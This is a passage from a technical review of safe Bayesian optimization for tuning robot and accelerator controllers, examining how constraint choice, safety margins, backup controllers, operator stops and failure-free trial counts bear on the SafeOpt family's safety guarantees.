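The nonlinear controller computes a commanded acceleration, (1/τ²)(r − x) + (2ζ/τ)(ṙ − ẋ), where x and ẋ are the drone's position and velocity, r and ṙ are the target values, τ is the time constant and ζ is the damping ratio. The seed had τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. The score was the average tracking error during the move. At first, the only safety requirement was that a setting perform at least about 75% as well as the seed.

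Under that requirement, the algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, and the team ended the run after the first serious crash. Cutting the time constant τ from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies the gain on position errors by nine and, if the damping ratio stays the same, the gain on velocity errors by three. The higher gains amplify noise in the position and velocity estimates by the same factors, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say this amplification is why high gains can cause crashes.

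Tracking error gives little warning that a drone is about to lose control. A more aggressive controller reaches the target sooner, so the score presumably kept improving until the drone was close to losing control. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because it would have ruled out the sluggish seed before the aggressive settings near the crash. The score for the team's earlier linear controller also penalised control effort, so high gains lowered the score before they became dangerous.

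The smooth model could not predict the abrupt drop in score at the crash, although in principle a large enough norm bound could allow for it. Suppose a crash adds as much tracking error as the seed's total error, which is five prior standard deviations in the team's model, between two settings a tenth of a lengthscale apart. Under their Matérn kernel, the function's norm is then at least 30, so a valid β is also above 30. The theorem would then have applied to the drone, but even with a noiseless measurement of the seed, the first step could have changed the time constant by only about 0.001, so the search would hardly have moved from the starting controller.

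Other robotics work treats crashes as a separate kind of data for a similar reason. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), which describes a four-legged robot learning to jump, notes that a failed trial often returns no score, only the fact that the robot failed. Many teams assign a fixed penalty instead, but Stenger and colleagues warn that keeping the score smooth at the boundary between successful trials and crashes can take considerable expertise.

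### A limit on rotation rate

The added constraint limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second) during the move. An overly aggressive controller makes the drone oscillate around its target, which causes fast rotation. If the rotation rate rises gradually with the gains, the model can use trials that are still safe to predict when the rate will approach the limit.

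With this constraint, the search stopped expanding before it reached the limit. It moved to larger damping ratios, which improved tracking by allowing slightly shorter time constants without faster rotation.

The limit was tight because the drone can hardly make the move without rotating at 0.4 radians per second, which left even a good setting a margin of at most about 0.1. The model's noise standard deviation was also 0.1, and its prior standard deviation was 0.25. If β was 2, as in the first experiment, a setting with the full margin would need five readings before the model classed it as safe, although trials at neighbouring settings could replace some of these. The algorithm therefore had little freedom to take long steps, whether or not its β was valid.

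Because the comparison keeps the drone, the manoeuvre, the controller and the search method the same, it is good evidence that the choice of constraint decided whether the search entered the region where the drone crashed. But it rests on one run of each kind, and the first ended early. The team also did not try other limits, such as 1 radian per second, or report how fast the drone can rotate before it becomes uncontrollable, so nobody can tell how much margin the 0.5 limit provided.

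The comparison shows that SafeOpt's search rule was not enough without the rotation limit, which came from people who knew that fast rotation is a symptom of an unstable drone. It does not show that the limit would have been enough by itself, because a search that measured rotation but ignored the confidence bounds could have gone straight to a time constant of 0.3 and exceeded the limit in flight.

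### Violations and damage

Violating a constraint does not necessarily damage the machine. For the circular flights, the drone team limited the average tracking error to 0.2 metres and also limited rotation. It was the tracking limit that kept the drone from flying faster. A drone that averages 21 centimetres off its circle violates this limit but is in no danger in an empty room.

Fiedler and colleagues add that even a crash may do no damage and only end an unsuccessful trial. A few crashes may then be worth accepting, because bolder exploration can find a better controller. For such cases, they recommend methods designed to handle crashes instead of SafeOpt.

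The gap between the limit and the point of damage can hide a faulty confidence bound. Suppose an algorithm is tuning a motor that burns out at 110 °C, and the engineer sets the limit at 80 °C. The model's predictions for untried settings have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and β is 2, so the algorithm accepts any setting with a predicted temperature of up to 72 °C. If every prediction is 15 °C (3.75 standard deviations) too low, every bound is wrong, but the accepted settings heat the motor to at most 87 °C, so it doesn't burn out.

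| Limit | Predicted temperature | Upper bound | Actual temperature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 60 °C | 68 °C | 75 °C | Recorded as safe |
| 80 °C | 72 °C | 80 °C | 87 °C | Violation, no damage |
| 105 °C | 97 °C | 105 °C | 112 °C | Motor burns out |

The algorithm and the error are the same in all three rows. With the limit at 80 °C, the motor can never get hotter than 87 °C, but with the limit at 105 °C, the same error can destroy it. If all the trials resembled the first row, a paper that reported only the number of violations would report none, and readers would not learn that the bounds had failed.

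More generally, if σ is the predicted standard deviation and m is the margin between the limit and damage, a setting that only just passes the safety test causes damage when the prediction is wrong by more than βσ + m. The margin therefore protects against damage as much as adding m/σ to β would. In the example, the 30 °C margin raises the effective β from 2 to 9.5, while the 5 °C margin raises it only to 3.25, which is less than the error of 3.75 standard deviations. A team whose theorem called for a β of 12 could get the same protection from β = 2 and a margin of ten standard deviations.

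A margin in degrees protects less where the model is very uncertain. If σ were 15 °C, the 30 °C margin would add only 2 to β. A margin also protects only if the measured quantity rises steadily towards the point of damage. No margin on tracking error would have protected the drone, since its tracking was presumably good until shortly before it crashed.

The simulations by Fiedler and colleagues had no such margin. Every trial below the threshold counted as a violation, however small the shortfall. Their violation rates therefore measure how often the algorithm breaks its constraint. A real machine with a wide margin could have the same rate without being damaged.

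### Loss limits on particle accelerators

The best-documented margins in this literature come from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on two accelerators there, mostly on a proton accelerator with an average beam power of 1.3 megawatts. Protons that stray from the beam make the equipment radioactive and can damage it. The algorithm adjusted the magnets that focus the beam before it enters the first of two cyclotrons, to reduce the total beam loss.

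Any of 224 signals, mostly currents and temperatures at the devices that trim the beam and readings from loss monitors, could shut the beam off. The team turned each signal into a constraint. In the configuration they recommend, a rising signal passes several levels:

1. At 90% of the limit given to the algorithm, the predicted upper bound rules a setting out.
2. At the limit itself, the trial counts as a violation. The team used the signal's warning level as the limit where one existed.
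3. At a higher level, the machine's protection system triggers an interlock, which stops the beam.
4. Damage lies beyond that, if the beam keeps running.

Where a signal had no warning level, the team used the interlock level as the limit.

These layers mattered because the confidence bounds were narrow. Kirschner and colleagues used β = 1, below even the usual rule of thumb. If the signals followed the model, a setting that only just passed the safety test would have a 16% chance of exceeding the 90% level. When the predicted standard deviation is a tenth of the limit, the margin raises the effective β from 1 to 2, so the chance of exceeding the limit itself is 2.3%. The gap between the warning and interlock levels adds more protection.

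Kirschner and colleagues also give a reason to keep a margin even if the bounds are valid. The model predicts the average signal at a setting, but the protection system reacts to the actual signal. If a signal averages 5% below its limit and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5%, about one reading in six will be over the limit. SafeOpt's theorem concerns the underlying function without noise, so a setting can be safe under the theorem and still break the constraint when the machine runs it. Stenger and colleagues define safe Bayesian optimization more strictly, by the noisy value in each trial.

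### Step size and the violations that occurred

The team also required each new trial to be within 0.1 of the best setting found so far, on a scale where each magnet's allowed range has length 1. The allowed range was itself cautious, since it was the one operators typically use for tuning. The team limited the distance because the feedback systems that keep the beam stable may not be able to follow an abrupt change. Operators can change the magnets slowly instead, but that takes time, and optimization without the limit on distance took about 1.5 times as long.

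The published settings suggest that the cap did little at the start of a run. With a lengthscale of 0.2 and a noiseless first reading at half the limit, the safety rule alone limits the first step to 0.06. The cap matters more later, when the safe set has grown and an uncapped search can jump across it.

The team first tested the methods at low beam intensity, where losses are smaller, with five magnets they had deliberately set badly. Later they tuned 16 magnets at full intensity, starting close to the best setting. That second test used an earlier configuration, which had no 10% margin and combined all 224 signals into one constraint on whichever signal was highest relative to its limit.

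| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low intensity | Safe search, with or without the step cap | No violations |
| Low intensity | The same kind of search without safety constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| Low intensity | Nelder–Mead, a standard search method | Violations at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 |
| Low intensity | CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | Violation at step 12, no interlock |
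| Full intensity | Safe search along the estimated best direction, capped | Two runs, no interlocks |
| Full intensity | Safe search changing one magnet at a time, capped | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
| Full intensity | CMA-ES | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |

The low-intensity test is evidence for the safety rule. Bayesian optimization without constraints caused an interlock, while the safe versions did not, even with a β far too small for the theorem to apply. The step cap cannot explain the difference, because the safe versions without the cap also had no violations. At full intensity, a search with the cap still caused an interlock.

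Kirschner and colleagues suggest that a noisy signal very close to its limit may have caused that interlock, or that the combined constraint may not have been smooth enough for the model. Taking the highest of many signals can hide a rise in one of the others. Suppose one signal stays at 60% of its limit while another rises from 20% by 10 points per step. The maximum stays at 60% for four steps and then starts to rise. With a separate constraint for each signal, the model could have used data on the second signal's rise from the first step.

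The test doesn't establish that the missing margin was to blame. The beam intensity, number of magnets, starting point and form of the constraint also differed from the first test, and the other safe search finished twice with no margin.

The team's test on the second accelerator, an X-ray laser, is less informative about safety. They combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint and observed no losses during the optimization, so the search never came near a limit.

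The constraint settings also needed expert judgement during use. Kirschner and colleagues advise operators to plot the predicted safe set after the first measurement and to adjust the lengthscale or the allowed ranges if the set looks wrong. They also recommend more cautious settings if the algorithm starts testing points close to or above a limit. This advice suits machines where an interlock usually limits the consequence of a violation to lost time, but not machines that a single violation would destroy.

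### Whether constraint choice counts against the theorem

A defender of the theorem can reply that every safety method needs someone to decide what counts as unsafe. An algorithm that runs only safe trials cannot learn the temperature at which a motor burns out. An accelerator's interlock needs a trip level, and a conventionally designed flight controller needs limits. Berkenkamp and colleagues take the constraints as given when they state the problem. The user has to supply limits even where safety is not at stake. In an example from Stenger and colleagues, tuning a controller to use as little energy as possible would set all its gains to zero if nobody limited the tracking error.

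This is a good defence of the theorem, because the theorem guarantees only that the stated constraints will hold. The drone's crash under a badly chosen constraint is not a counterexample, and neither would be a crash caused by a wrong norm bound. But the defence doesn't justify giving the theorem extra credit for the safe flights that followed, because the search method was the same before and after the team added the rotation limit.

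An interlock needs only a signal that crosses a threshold in time to prevent damage, but the Gaussian-process approach needs one that changes gradually from one setting to the next, so that safe trials contain information about unsafe ones. For example, a record of whether the drone crashed would describe the hazard perfectly but be almost useless for predicting it.

The theory helped here, because its smoothness assumption explains why tracking error was a poor constraint and what a better one should look like. But in the team's extended theorem, adding the rotation limit makes the required β grow faster as trials accumulate, because each trial now measures several functions.

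A valid β would add more where a wide margin reduces performance more. A limit set well short of a crash slows the drone somewhat, which hardly matters in a laboratory. The proton accelerator has less room for a margin, because beam losses already limit its performance and a lower loss limit could rule out useful settings. Bounds that are reliable close to the limit would therefore be more useful there, but the full-intensity test had neither a proven β nor the 10% margin.

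## What backup controllers, emergency stops and human supervisors contribute

SafeOpt decides whether a setting is safe before the trial begins and does not intervene once the machine is running, even if the trial is going badly. Some protections that can intervene during a trial, such as GoSafeOpt's backup controllers, are covered by the method's safety theorem. Others, such as emergency stops and human supervisors, are not, and a paper may never mention them. The two kinds also fail differently, because a backup that relies on the algorithm's own confidence bounds can fail for the same reason as the search.

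### Backups learned from earlier trials

*GoSafe* searches for separate safe regions in three stages. It begins with an ordinary SafeOpt search. It then runs controllers already classed as safe from different starting positions and speeds, to learn which states each controller can recover from. Finally, it tries settings outside the safe set while monitoring the machine's state. If the state reaches the edge of the region from which a known controller can recover, that controller takes over.

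The second stage becomes impractical when the state has more than about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a list that records, for each safe trial, the states the machine passed through and the controller that was running. If the machine later returns to one of those states, the same controller should keep it safe again.

The machine will rarely return to exactly the same state, so the rule allows some distance. A trial may continue as long as the list contains a state and controller for which

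l ≥ L·(d + Ξ)

Here l is the lower bound on the controller's safety margin, d is the distance between the machine's current state and the recorded one, Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements, and L is the most margin that can be lost per unit of distance. When no entry on the list passes this test, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

Suppose a recorded controller keeps a robot arm at least 10 centimetres from a wall, L is 2, and the arm can move at most 1 centimetre between measurements (Ξ). This example ignores velocity, which the real state includes. The trial may continue while the arm is within 4 centimetres of the recorded state. If the next measurement finds it 5 centimetres away, the backup takes over, and the worst-case margin is 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, which is just enough. Without Ξ in the rule, the arm could drift too far between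 measurements before the backup took over.

The safety theorem for GoSafeOpt needs everything that SafeOpt's needs, including a known norm bound, and adds some conditions of its own:

- The engineer knows L and Ξ.
- The measured state contains everything that affects what the machine does next.
- The constraint applies to the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance from a wall. A limit on total cost would not work, because the machine might have used up most of its allowance before the backup took over.

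*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) criticizes earlier methods for relying on known backup policies, because it is unclear how to find them. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt largely address this by collecting backups as they explore, starting from the safe seed.

### How often the backup took over

GoSafe tuned two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum. It ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn the recoverable states before starting the global search. The backup controller ended most of the global trials early, although the paper gives no exact count. The search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. In several runs of the whole algorithm, the pole never dropped.

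For comparison, the team ran a method that discourages unsafe trials but does not forbid them. It found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. These failures show that the search range contained unsafe settings, so the backup probably prevented some falls. They don't show how many, because the other method chose different settings and used a lengthscale ten times as long. The GoSafe team also point out that a trial they stopped early would not necessarily have failed. Since the pendulum evidently survived 17 failures, they could have rerun the stopped settings with the backup switched off and counted the falls.

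The backup also had a generous margin. The constraint required the pole and the rotating arm to stay within 90 degrees of centre, or 1.57 radians. The backup took over whenever the lower bound on the remaining distance fell below 1. If that distance was in radians, as its definition implies, the algorithm intervened once it could no longer rule out a swing of more than about 33 degrees. The theorem didn't justify that choice, or the team's constant β of 3. (Their notation defines β as the square of the multiplier, so the multiplier was only about 1.7 if they followed it literally.)

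Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint robot arm, which had to follow a path near a wall. The algorithm tuned three stiffness values, each between zero and 1.2 times the manufacturer's setting, starting from 0.6. It never violated the constraint in three runs of 50 trials each, and it found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. The best stiffness in two of the three directions was at the top of the range.

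The version of SafeOpt also had no violations in its 150 trials, so the comparison shows that the backup allowed a wider search with no observed loss of safety, but not how many collisions the backup prevented. Sukhija and colleagues illustrate one occasion when the arm headed for the wall and the backup turned it away, but they don't say how often this happened. The backup could take over only in global trials, and the algorithm did up to 20 local trials before each group of at most five global ones. If the local phases kept their full length, only about 10 of the 50 trials in a run were global.

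The arm experiment also departed from the theorem in several ways. β was 3, while one of the simulated tasks used 4. The team replaced the rule above with a quicker one, which checks whether the arm is close enough to recorded states with good margins. Safe distances for the quicker rule can be derived from L and Ξ, but the team set them by kernel correlations of 0.90 and 0.94, which correspond to 0.46 and 0.35 lengthscales. The state consisted of six numbers for the tool's position and velocity, although a seven-joint arm can hold its tool in the same place in many postures. The team also fine-tuned some of the algorithm's settings beforehand in controlled experiments on the arm, and the 150 trials do not include those experiments.

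The backup's trigger uses the same kind of lower bound as the search. If β is too small or the lengthscale too long, the algorithm can overestimate the safety of its backups as well as its settings, and switch to the backups too late. There was no sign of this in the simulations. In one task, about one trial in a thousand was unsafe, and all the failures occurred in the local SafeOpt stage, which ran without a backup.

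### Resetting to a backup when conditions change

Holzapfel and colleagues use a backup controller to guard against a different danger, a change in the machine or its task that makes old data misleading. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt, compares each flight's score with the Gaussian process's prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it discards the old data, flies the next round with the backup controller, sets a new safety limit from that flight and restarts the search.

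This backup works between flights, so it can't rescue a drone that is already falling. The safety proof assumes that the backup is stable under all the conditions that may arise, that the algorithm detects every change that matters, and that the controller in use when the change happens doesn't cause a crash. The third assumption takes for granted the hardest part of the problem, which is surviving the first flight after the change. Given all three, safety follows almost immediately from SafeOpt's theorem.

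The hardware was a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter, and the backup controller used the gains in the manufacturer's firmware. The algorithm tuned four gains, each between 0 and 10, and many combinations in that range were unstable. The battery allowed 20 rounds in two of the experiments, 9 of them for learning, and 16 rounds in the third, 7 of them for learning. Holzapfel and colleagues set β to 2 because that value was common in the literature and allowed faster learning than a more cautious β that grows over time.

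They also departed from the theory in setting the reset threshold. The theoretical threshold grows with time, so the algorithm could miss a change in later rounds. They therefore cut the threshold's noise term to a quarter of its theoretical value and its other term to three quarters. The lower threshold makes the algorithm return to the backup more readily, which has the opposite effect on safety from the lower β, which makes it try riskier settings.

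In the harshest hardware test, the team multiplied the gains of the drone's inner attitude controller by 0.4 partway through. They compared the new algorithm with two versions of SafeOpt, one limited to the same number of learning rounds and one that never stopped searching.

| Algorithm | Crashes in simulation, gains multiplied by 0.65 | Crashes on hardware, gains multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
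| Event-Triggered SafeOpt | None | 0 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, limited search | None | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, unlimited search | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |

The simulation is strong evidence that resetting prevents crashes when the search would otherwise continue with outdated data. The hardware result is weaker evidence, since an algorithm with a true crash rate of one in five would still have an 11% chance of ten clean runs. In every experiment, the change came after the learning rounds had ended, when the algorithm was repeating its best controller. Its predictions were therefore precise, which made a change easier to detect. During learning, the algorithm deliberately picks settings with uncertain scores, which raises the threshold for detecting one.

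### A computed controller that overrides the learner

GoSafe gets its backups from trials, but a backup can also be computed from a physical model before the robot starts learning. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) combined this kind of calculation with a learned model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it on quadrotors.

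Reachability analysis computes the region of states from which a machine can stay within its limits forever, even if unmodelled forces, up to a given bound, always push it in the worst direction. It also produces a controller that keeps the machine inside this safe region. The learner may do anything in the interior, but the controller takes over at the boundary.

For example, suppose full thrust slows a falling drone at 5 metres per second squared, with an error of up to 1.5 either way. A drone falling at 2 metres per second then needs at most v²/2a = 4/7, or about 0.57 metres, to stop, so the safety controller must apply full thrust by that height. If the error is actually 3, the drone slows at only 2 metres per second squared and needs a full metre. Even if the controller works as designed, it will start braking at 0.57 metres and the drone will hit the floor at about 1.3 metres per second.

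Akametalu (2018) states in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* that the controller ensures safety as long as the model and the assumed disturbances capture the true system. The amount of computation required also becomes very large as the number of state variables grows. The quadrotor tests used only two, height and vertical speed, and relied on an onboard controller for sideways stability.

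In the first of these tests, Fisac and colleagues gave a quadrotor a learning controller whose weights were all zero. The drone went into free fall when it was released in mid-air. Near the floor, the safety controller took over, commanded full thrust and brought the drone to a hover. It kept intervening at first, which slowed the learning, but after about 40 seconds the learning controller could make the drone climb without help. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its target height, and the safety controller intervened only during fast descents.

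Of all the experiments with backups, this one gives the clearest evidence that the backup prevented a crash, because no comparison run is needed to know that a drone in free fall would have hit the ground. The safety came from a simple model of vertical flight, calibrated on a scale, and a hand-set allowance of 1.5 metres per second squared for the model's errors. The Gaussian process played no part in preventing the crash.

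The second test introduced the Gaussian process, which learned the unmodelled force at each height and speed. The team used the model's 95% interval at each state separately as the force bound, with no norm bound, and refitted the kernel by maximum likelihood with each batch of data. After 10 seconds of flight, the new bound was too narrow in places and the computed safe region was too large, so the safety calculation was temporarily less reliable than it had been with the hand-set allowance.

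A separate check caught the error. During flight, the method uses new measurements to update the probability that the force at the drone's current state lies within the old bound. For example, if the old bound was 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction, and new measurements shift the prediction by 1.5 standard deviations without changing its spread, the probability falls from 95% to 68%. If it drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the drone is still well inside the computed safe region. In the test, this controller kept the drone away from the floor until a model based on 20 seconds of data gave a better bound.

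In the third test, the team changed the drone's environment instead of its model. They allowed for disturbances of up to 2 metres per second squared and, about 45 seconds into the flight, switched on a fan that blew at the drone near the floor. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the computed safety controller was active in both flights. Fisac and colleagues show only one flight of each kind, but the difference recurred when the target height was again within the airflow.

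The fan test shows how a backup can share a fault with the system it protects. The computed controller failed because its force bound was wrong. The check kept the other flight safe by comparing that bound with what the drone was experiencing. The theory behind the check guarantees only that, with at least the stated probability, the safety controller does not reduce the computed margin at that instant. A guarantee for the whole flight requires the probability that the bound holds along an entire boundary, and the available numerical methods could compute this for only about 25 points.

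### Protection outside the theorem

An emergency stop that cuts the power doesn't depend on β, a kernel or a force bound, so it is valuable when the algorithm's assumptions fail. Because the stop is separate from the algorithm, its contribution is also easy to leave out of a paper about the algorithm.

Fisac and colleagues describe how earlier teams protected learning robots. A trained pilot could take over an autonomous helicopter at any time. A car learned to slide sideways on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor flew inside a safety net. Fisac and colleagues criticize these measures as hard to generalize and note that handing control to a pilot is itself a common cause of accidents. They do not say what protected their own drones beyond the safety controller.

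A pilot, an operator or an interlock can end a trial before it breaks a constraint, which lowers the number of violations. A net or an empty track doesn't change the number of violations but reduces the damage they cause. A tether can do either, depending on whether it stops the robot before the limit or catches it afterwards. A motion-capture arena mainly supplies the accurate positions that a backup needs to trigger at the right time, and its empty floor gives a drone little to hit.

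Published accounts say much more about the automatic backups than about the people in the room:

| Experiment | What could take over | How often it did | Operators and emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GoSafe*, pendulum | A learned backup, during the trial | In most global trials, no exact count | Not mentioned |
| Sukhija and colleagues, robot arm | A learned backup, during the trial | One case shown, no count | Not mentioned |
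| Holzapfel and colleagues, quadcopter | The firmware's gains, on the next flight | After significant changes, no count for hardware | Not mentioned |
| Fisac and colleagues, quadrotors | A computed controller, during the flight | Marked on flight plots, no count | Described only for earlier projects |

Berkenkamp and colleagues, by contrast, say that their quadrotor trials ran without human intervention. If so, a watchful operator cannot explain their clean flights. People may still have had a role between trials, such as ending the run after the crash under the tracking-error constraint.

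A team may not mention an emergency stop because nobody used it, or because every laboratory has one and it seemed too obvious to report. The "not mentioned" entries are therefore not evidence that somebody rescued a robot.

An unreported rescue by an operator is unlikely in a sudden failure, such as a drone losing thrust. A drone that loses thrust one metre up reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, which leaves very little time to notice and react, and cutting the power would not help. A rescue is more plausible with a slow robot arm, a heating motor or an oscillation that builds over several seconds, because a person has time to see the problem coming.

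### What an unreported stop does to the count

Suppose a team runs 50 trials. An operator stops 5 of them because they look dangerous, and 1 of the other 45 breaks the constraint. If the operator had left the machine alone, 3 of the 5 stopped trials would have broken it too, so the algorithm's real violation rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. The reported rate depends on what the team does with the stopped trials:

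| Treatment of the 5 stopped trials | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 1 in 50, or 2% |
| Left out | 1 in 45, or 2.2% |
| Counted as violations | 6 in 50, or 12% |

Leaving out the stopped trials gives almost the same violation rate as counting them as safe. Operators stop the trials that look worst, so leaving those out removes most of the evidence against the algorithm. Counting every stop as a violation overstates the rate, because some stops are false alarms. If the team reports the 5 stops separately, readers can work out that the violation rate would have been between 2% and 12% if those trials had continued.

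The same applies to automatic backups if we want to know how safe the search would be on its own. If we are judging the whole algorithm, a trial that its own backup ended safely is a success. An operator's stop is different, because the operator is not part of the algorithm and may not be there when someone else uses it.

An early stop can also make a setting look safer than it is. If an operator halts an arm 6 centimetres from a wall and the software records 6 centimetres as the closest approach, the model will predict that the setting is fairly safe, and the algorithm may admit neighbouring settings as safe. Both backup algorithms avoid this. GoSafe enters a constraint value of zero for a stopped trial, which puts the setting at the limit. GoSafeOpt leaves the result out of its model and lists the setting as failed. It can retry the setting later if it has learned better backups.

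A log that allowed readers to judge these effects would not have to be long. For each run it should contain:

- every trial, including aborted trials and those used to set up the algorithm, with the settings and the predicted safety margin
- the protections in place, even if nobody used them, and any rule agreed beforehand for when an operator should step in
- for each stop, whether the algorithm, a separate interlock or a person caused it, and why
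- the machine's state at that moment and its distance from the limit
- how the team counted the stopped trial, and what value the model received
- the result of any later attempt, in a simulator or with extra protection, to find out what would have happened without the stop

A run with no interventions should also be recorded. A sentence such as "No operator stopped a trial, and the emergency stop was available but unused" would let readers distinguish a run that needed no intervention from one whose interventions went unreported.

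## What failure-free trials and baseline comparisons can show

A failure-free record may not prove much, even if a complete log shows that nobody had to step in. How much it proves depends on how many independent runs the team made and on what a different search would have done on the same machine. The experiment on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, is useful because it combines a failure-free hardware record with a simulated comparison in which one method broke the constraint.

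### The Go1 experiment

Widmer and colleagues used GoSafeOpt to tune the robot's feedback gains, but a model-based controller underneath did much of the work of walking. A planner chose how the body and feet should move, using a simplified model that treats the robot as an inverted pendulum of variable height. A second stage used a more detailed model to turn the plan into joint torques. It respected the limits of friction at the feet and gave top priority to keeping the planted feet in place. The last stage corrected each torque:

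commanded torque = planned torque + k_p × (angle error) + k_d × (speed error)

The planned torques alone did not produce the intended motion on the real robot, mainly because the models left out joint friction and motor behaviour. The gains k_p and k_d had to make up for this. The algorithm tuned six of these gains, starting from values the team had roughly tuned by hand.

A trial violated the constraint if the combined error of the joint angles exceeded a fixed limit at any moment, which could happen without the robot falling. In each repetition, the robot made 50 trials with a trot and then 50 with a crawl, a slower gait in which each foot is on the ground for three quarters of the stride. The model included five numbers describing the gait, so data from the trot helped it make predictions about the crawl.

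Three repetitions gave 300 trials with no violations. Tracking errors fell considerably, and the tuned robot could recover from pushes and stay stable with socks on its feet. It crashed easily under those conditions with the starting gains.

The team compared GoSafeOpt with other methods only in simulation, with ten repetitions, and added disturbances at the joints to imitate the mismatch between model and robot. GP-UCB, a form of Bayesian optimization with no safety rule, broke the constraint in 4.7% of its trials with the trot and 8% with the crawl. SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt never broke it. GoSafeOpt performed nearly as well as GP-UCB on the trot despite its caution.

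The simulation tested a more cautious configuration than the one on the robot. Its lengthscales for the gains were 0.05 and 0.1, compared with 0.3 on hardware, so if both searches scaled the gains in the same way, the robot's first steps could be three to six times as long. The published settings also imply eight gains in simulation instead of six. The backup controller's trigger was looser on hardware. In simulation, the backup took over when the robot's state was more than about 2.6 units from any recorded state with a large safety margin, while on the real robot the limit was 3.9. Noisy speed measurements may have made the looser trigger necessary, but the simulation results don't show that it was safe.

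Widmer and colleagues fixed β at 16 in all experiments without deriving it from a norm bound. In their theorem, β is the multiplier itself. At the start of a run, with a 1% failure probability and the correct noise scale, a multiplier of 16 is enough for a function with a norm of up to about 13. If their software treated β as the square of the multiplier, as some related papers do, the multiplier was only 4, which is enough for a norm of up to about 1.

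They single out a known Lipschitz constant as one of the theorem's conditions that real applications may not meet. Users generally don't know this constant, and Widmer and colleagues say this often leads to overly conservative settings. A bad choice of backup settings can make the global search unsafe or prevent it entirely.

They also added a penalty on joint speed to the score for the hardware runs, because experiments had shown that it steered the search away from gains that made the motors vibrate. Those experiments presumably came before the 300 trials and are not counted among them.

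### What 300 clean trials rule out

If trials are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the probability of no violations in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Assuming independence, the Go1 record therefore rules out violation rates above about 1% per trial with 95% confidence.

The 300 trials probably weren't independent, because they all used the same robot and each depended on the results of earlier ones. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a repetition and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 300 trials count as about 50 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 6%.

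SafeOpt's theorem covers whole runs, so repetitions are more relevant than individual trials. Three repetitions without a violation are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63% per repetition, because at that rate all three would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³). Treating the trials as independent doesn't lower this figure, since a 1% violation rate per trial gives a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 trials.

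The 63% is a limit, not an estimate. After three clean repetitions, someone who initially considered every failure probability equally likely would give the fourth an 80% chance of being clean. An engineer who knows the robot could reasonably be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from that knowledge, not from the three repetitions.

It takes 299 repetitions without a violation, or 473 with one, to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per repetition is below 1%. On the Go1, 299 repetitions would mean 29,900 trials. Even then, the result would apply only to that robot with those starting gains and settings.

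### What the unconstrained baseline shows

If GP-UCB had violated the constraint on the real robot as often as it did in simulation, 150 trials with each gait would have produced about 19 violations. If the trials were independent, the chance of seeing none would have been about 3 in a billion. Under these assumptions, luck cannot explain the absence of violations on hardware, and GoSafeOpt must have avoided settings that an unconstrained search would have tried.

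The calculation depends on how the violations cluster across repetitions, and Widmer and colleagues report only averages. If nine in ten simulated repetitions contained a violation, the probability of three clean repetitions would be 0.1%. If all the violations came from one repetition in ten, it would be 73%. The simulation is stronger evidence because the safe methods were tested under the same disturbances as GP-UCB and had no violations.

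However, GP-UCB, which has no safety rule, also stayed within the limit in 95.3% of trials with the trot and 92% with the crawl, so the task was fairly low-risk. One likely reason is that the score and the constraint both measured joint error, so searching for better gains usually moved the robot away from the limit. On the quadrotor, by contrast, optimizing the tracking score moved the search towards a crash until the team added a rotation limit.

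These percentages don't show how much of the search range was safe, because GP-UCB concentrates on promising gains as it learns. Testing a few thousand random settings in the simulator would measure that with little effort. If 95% of them were safe, a failure-free record would be due in large part to the choice of range, but if only 20% were safe, the search would have contributed much more.

GP-UCB is the wrong control for judging GoSafeOpt's theorem, because it lacks GoSafeOpt's lower-bound rule, gradual expansion from the seed and backup. The comparison supports GoSafeOpt as a whole, but a team could have built a similar method without proving anything about it.

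The control needed here is a cautious search that starts from the same seed and uses the same limits and backup, but has no proven bound. If that search also had no violations, little of the clean record could be credited to the theorem. If it had violations where the version with the proven bound had none, the width of the bounds would have made a difference to safety.

### Cautious search without a proven safety bound

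A good candidate for this control is the method that Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020), in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, call confidence region Bayesian optimization. It tries a setting only if the Gaussian process is reasonably certain about it:

σ(a) ≤ γ·s

where s is the prior standard deviation and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The rule has no safety threshold. It keeps the search near settings that the machine has already tried, whether their scores were good or bad.

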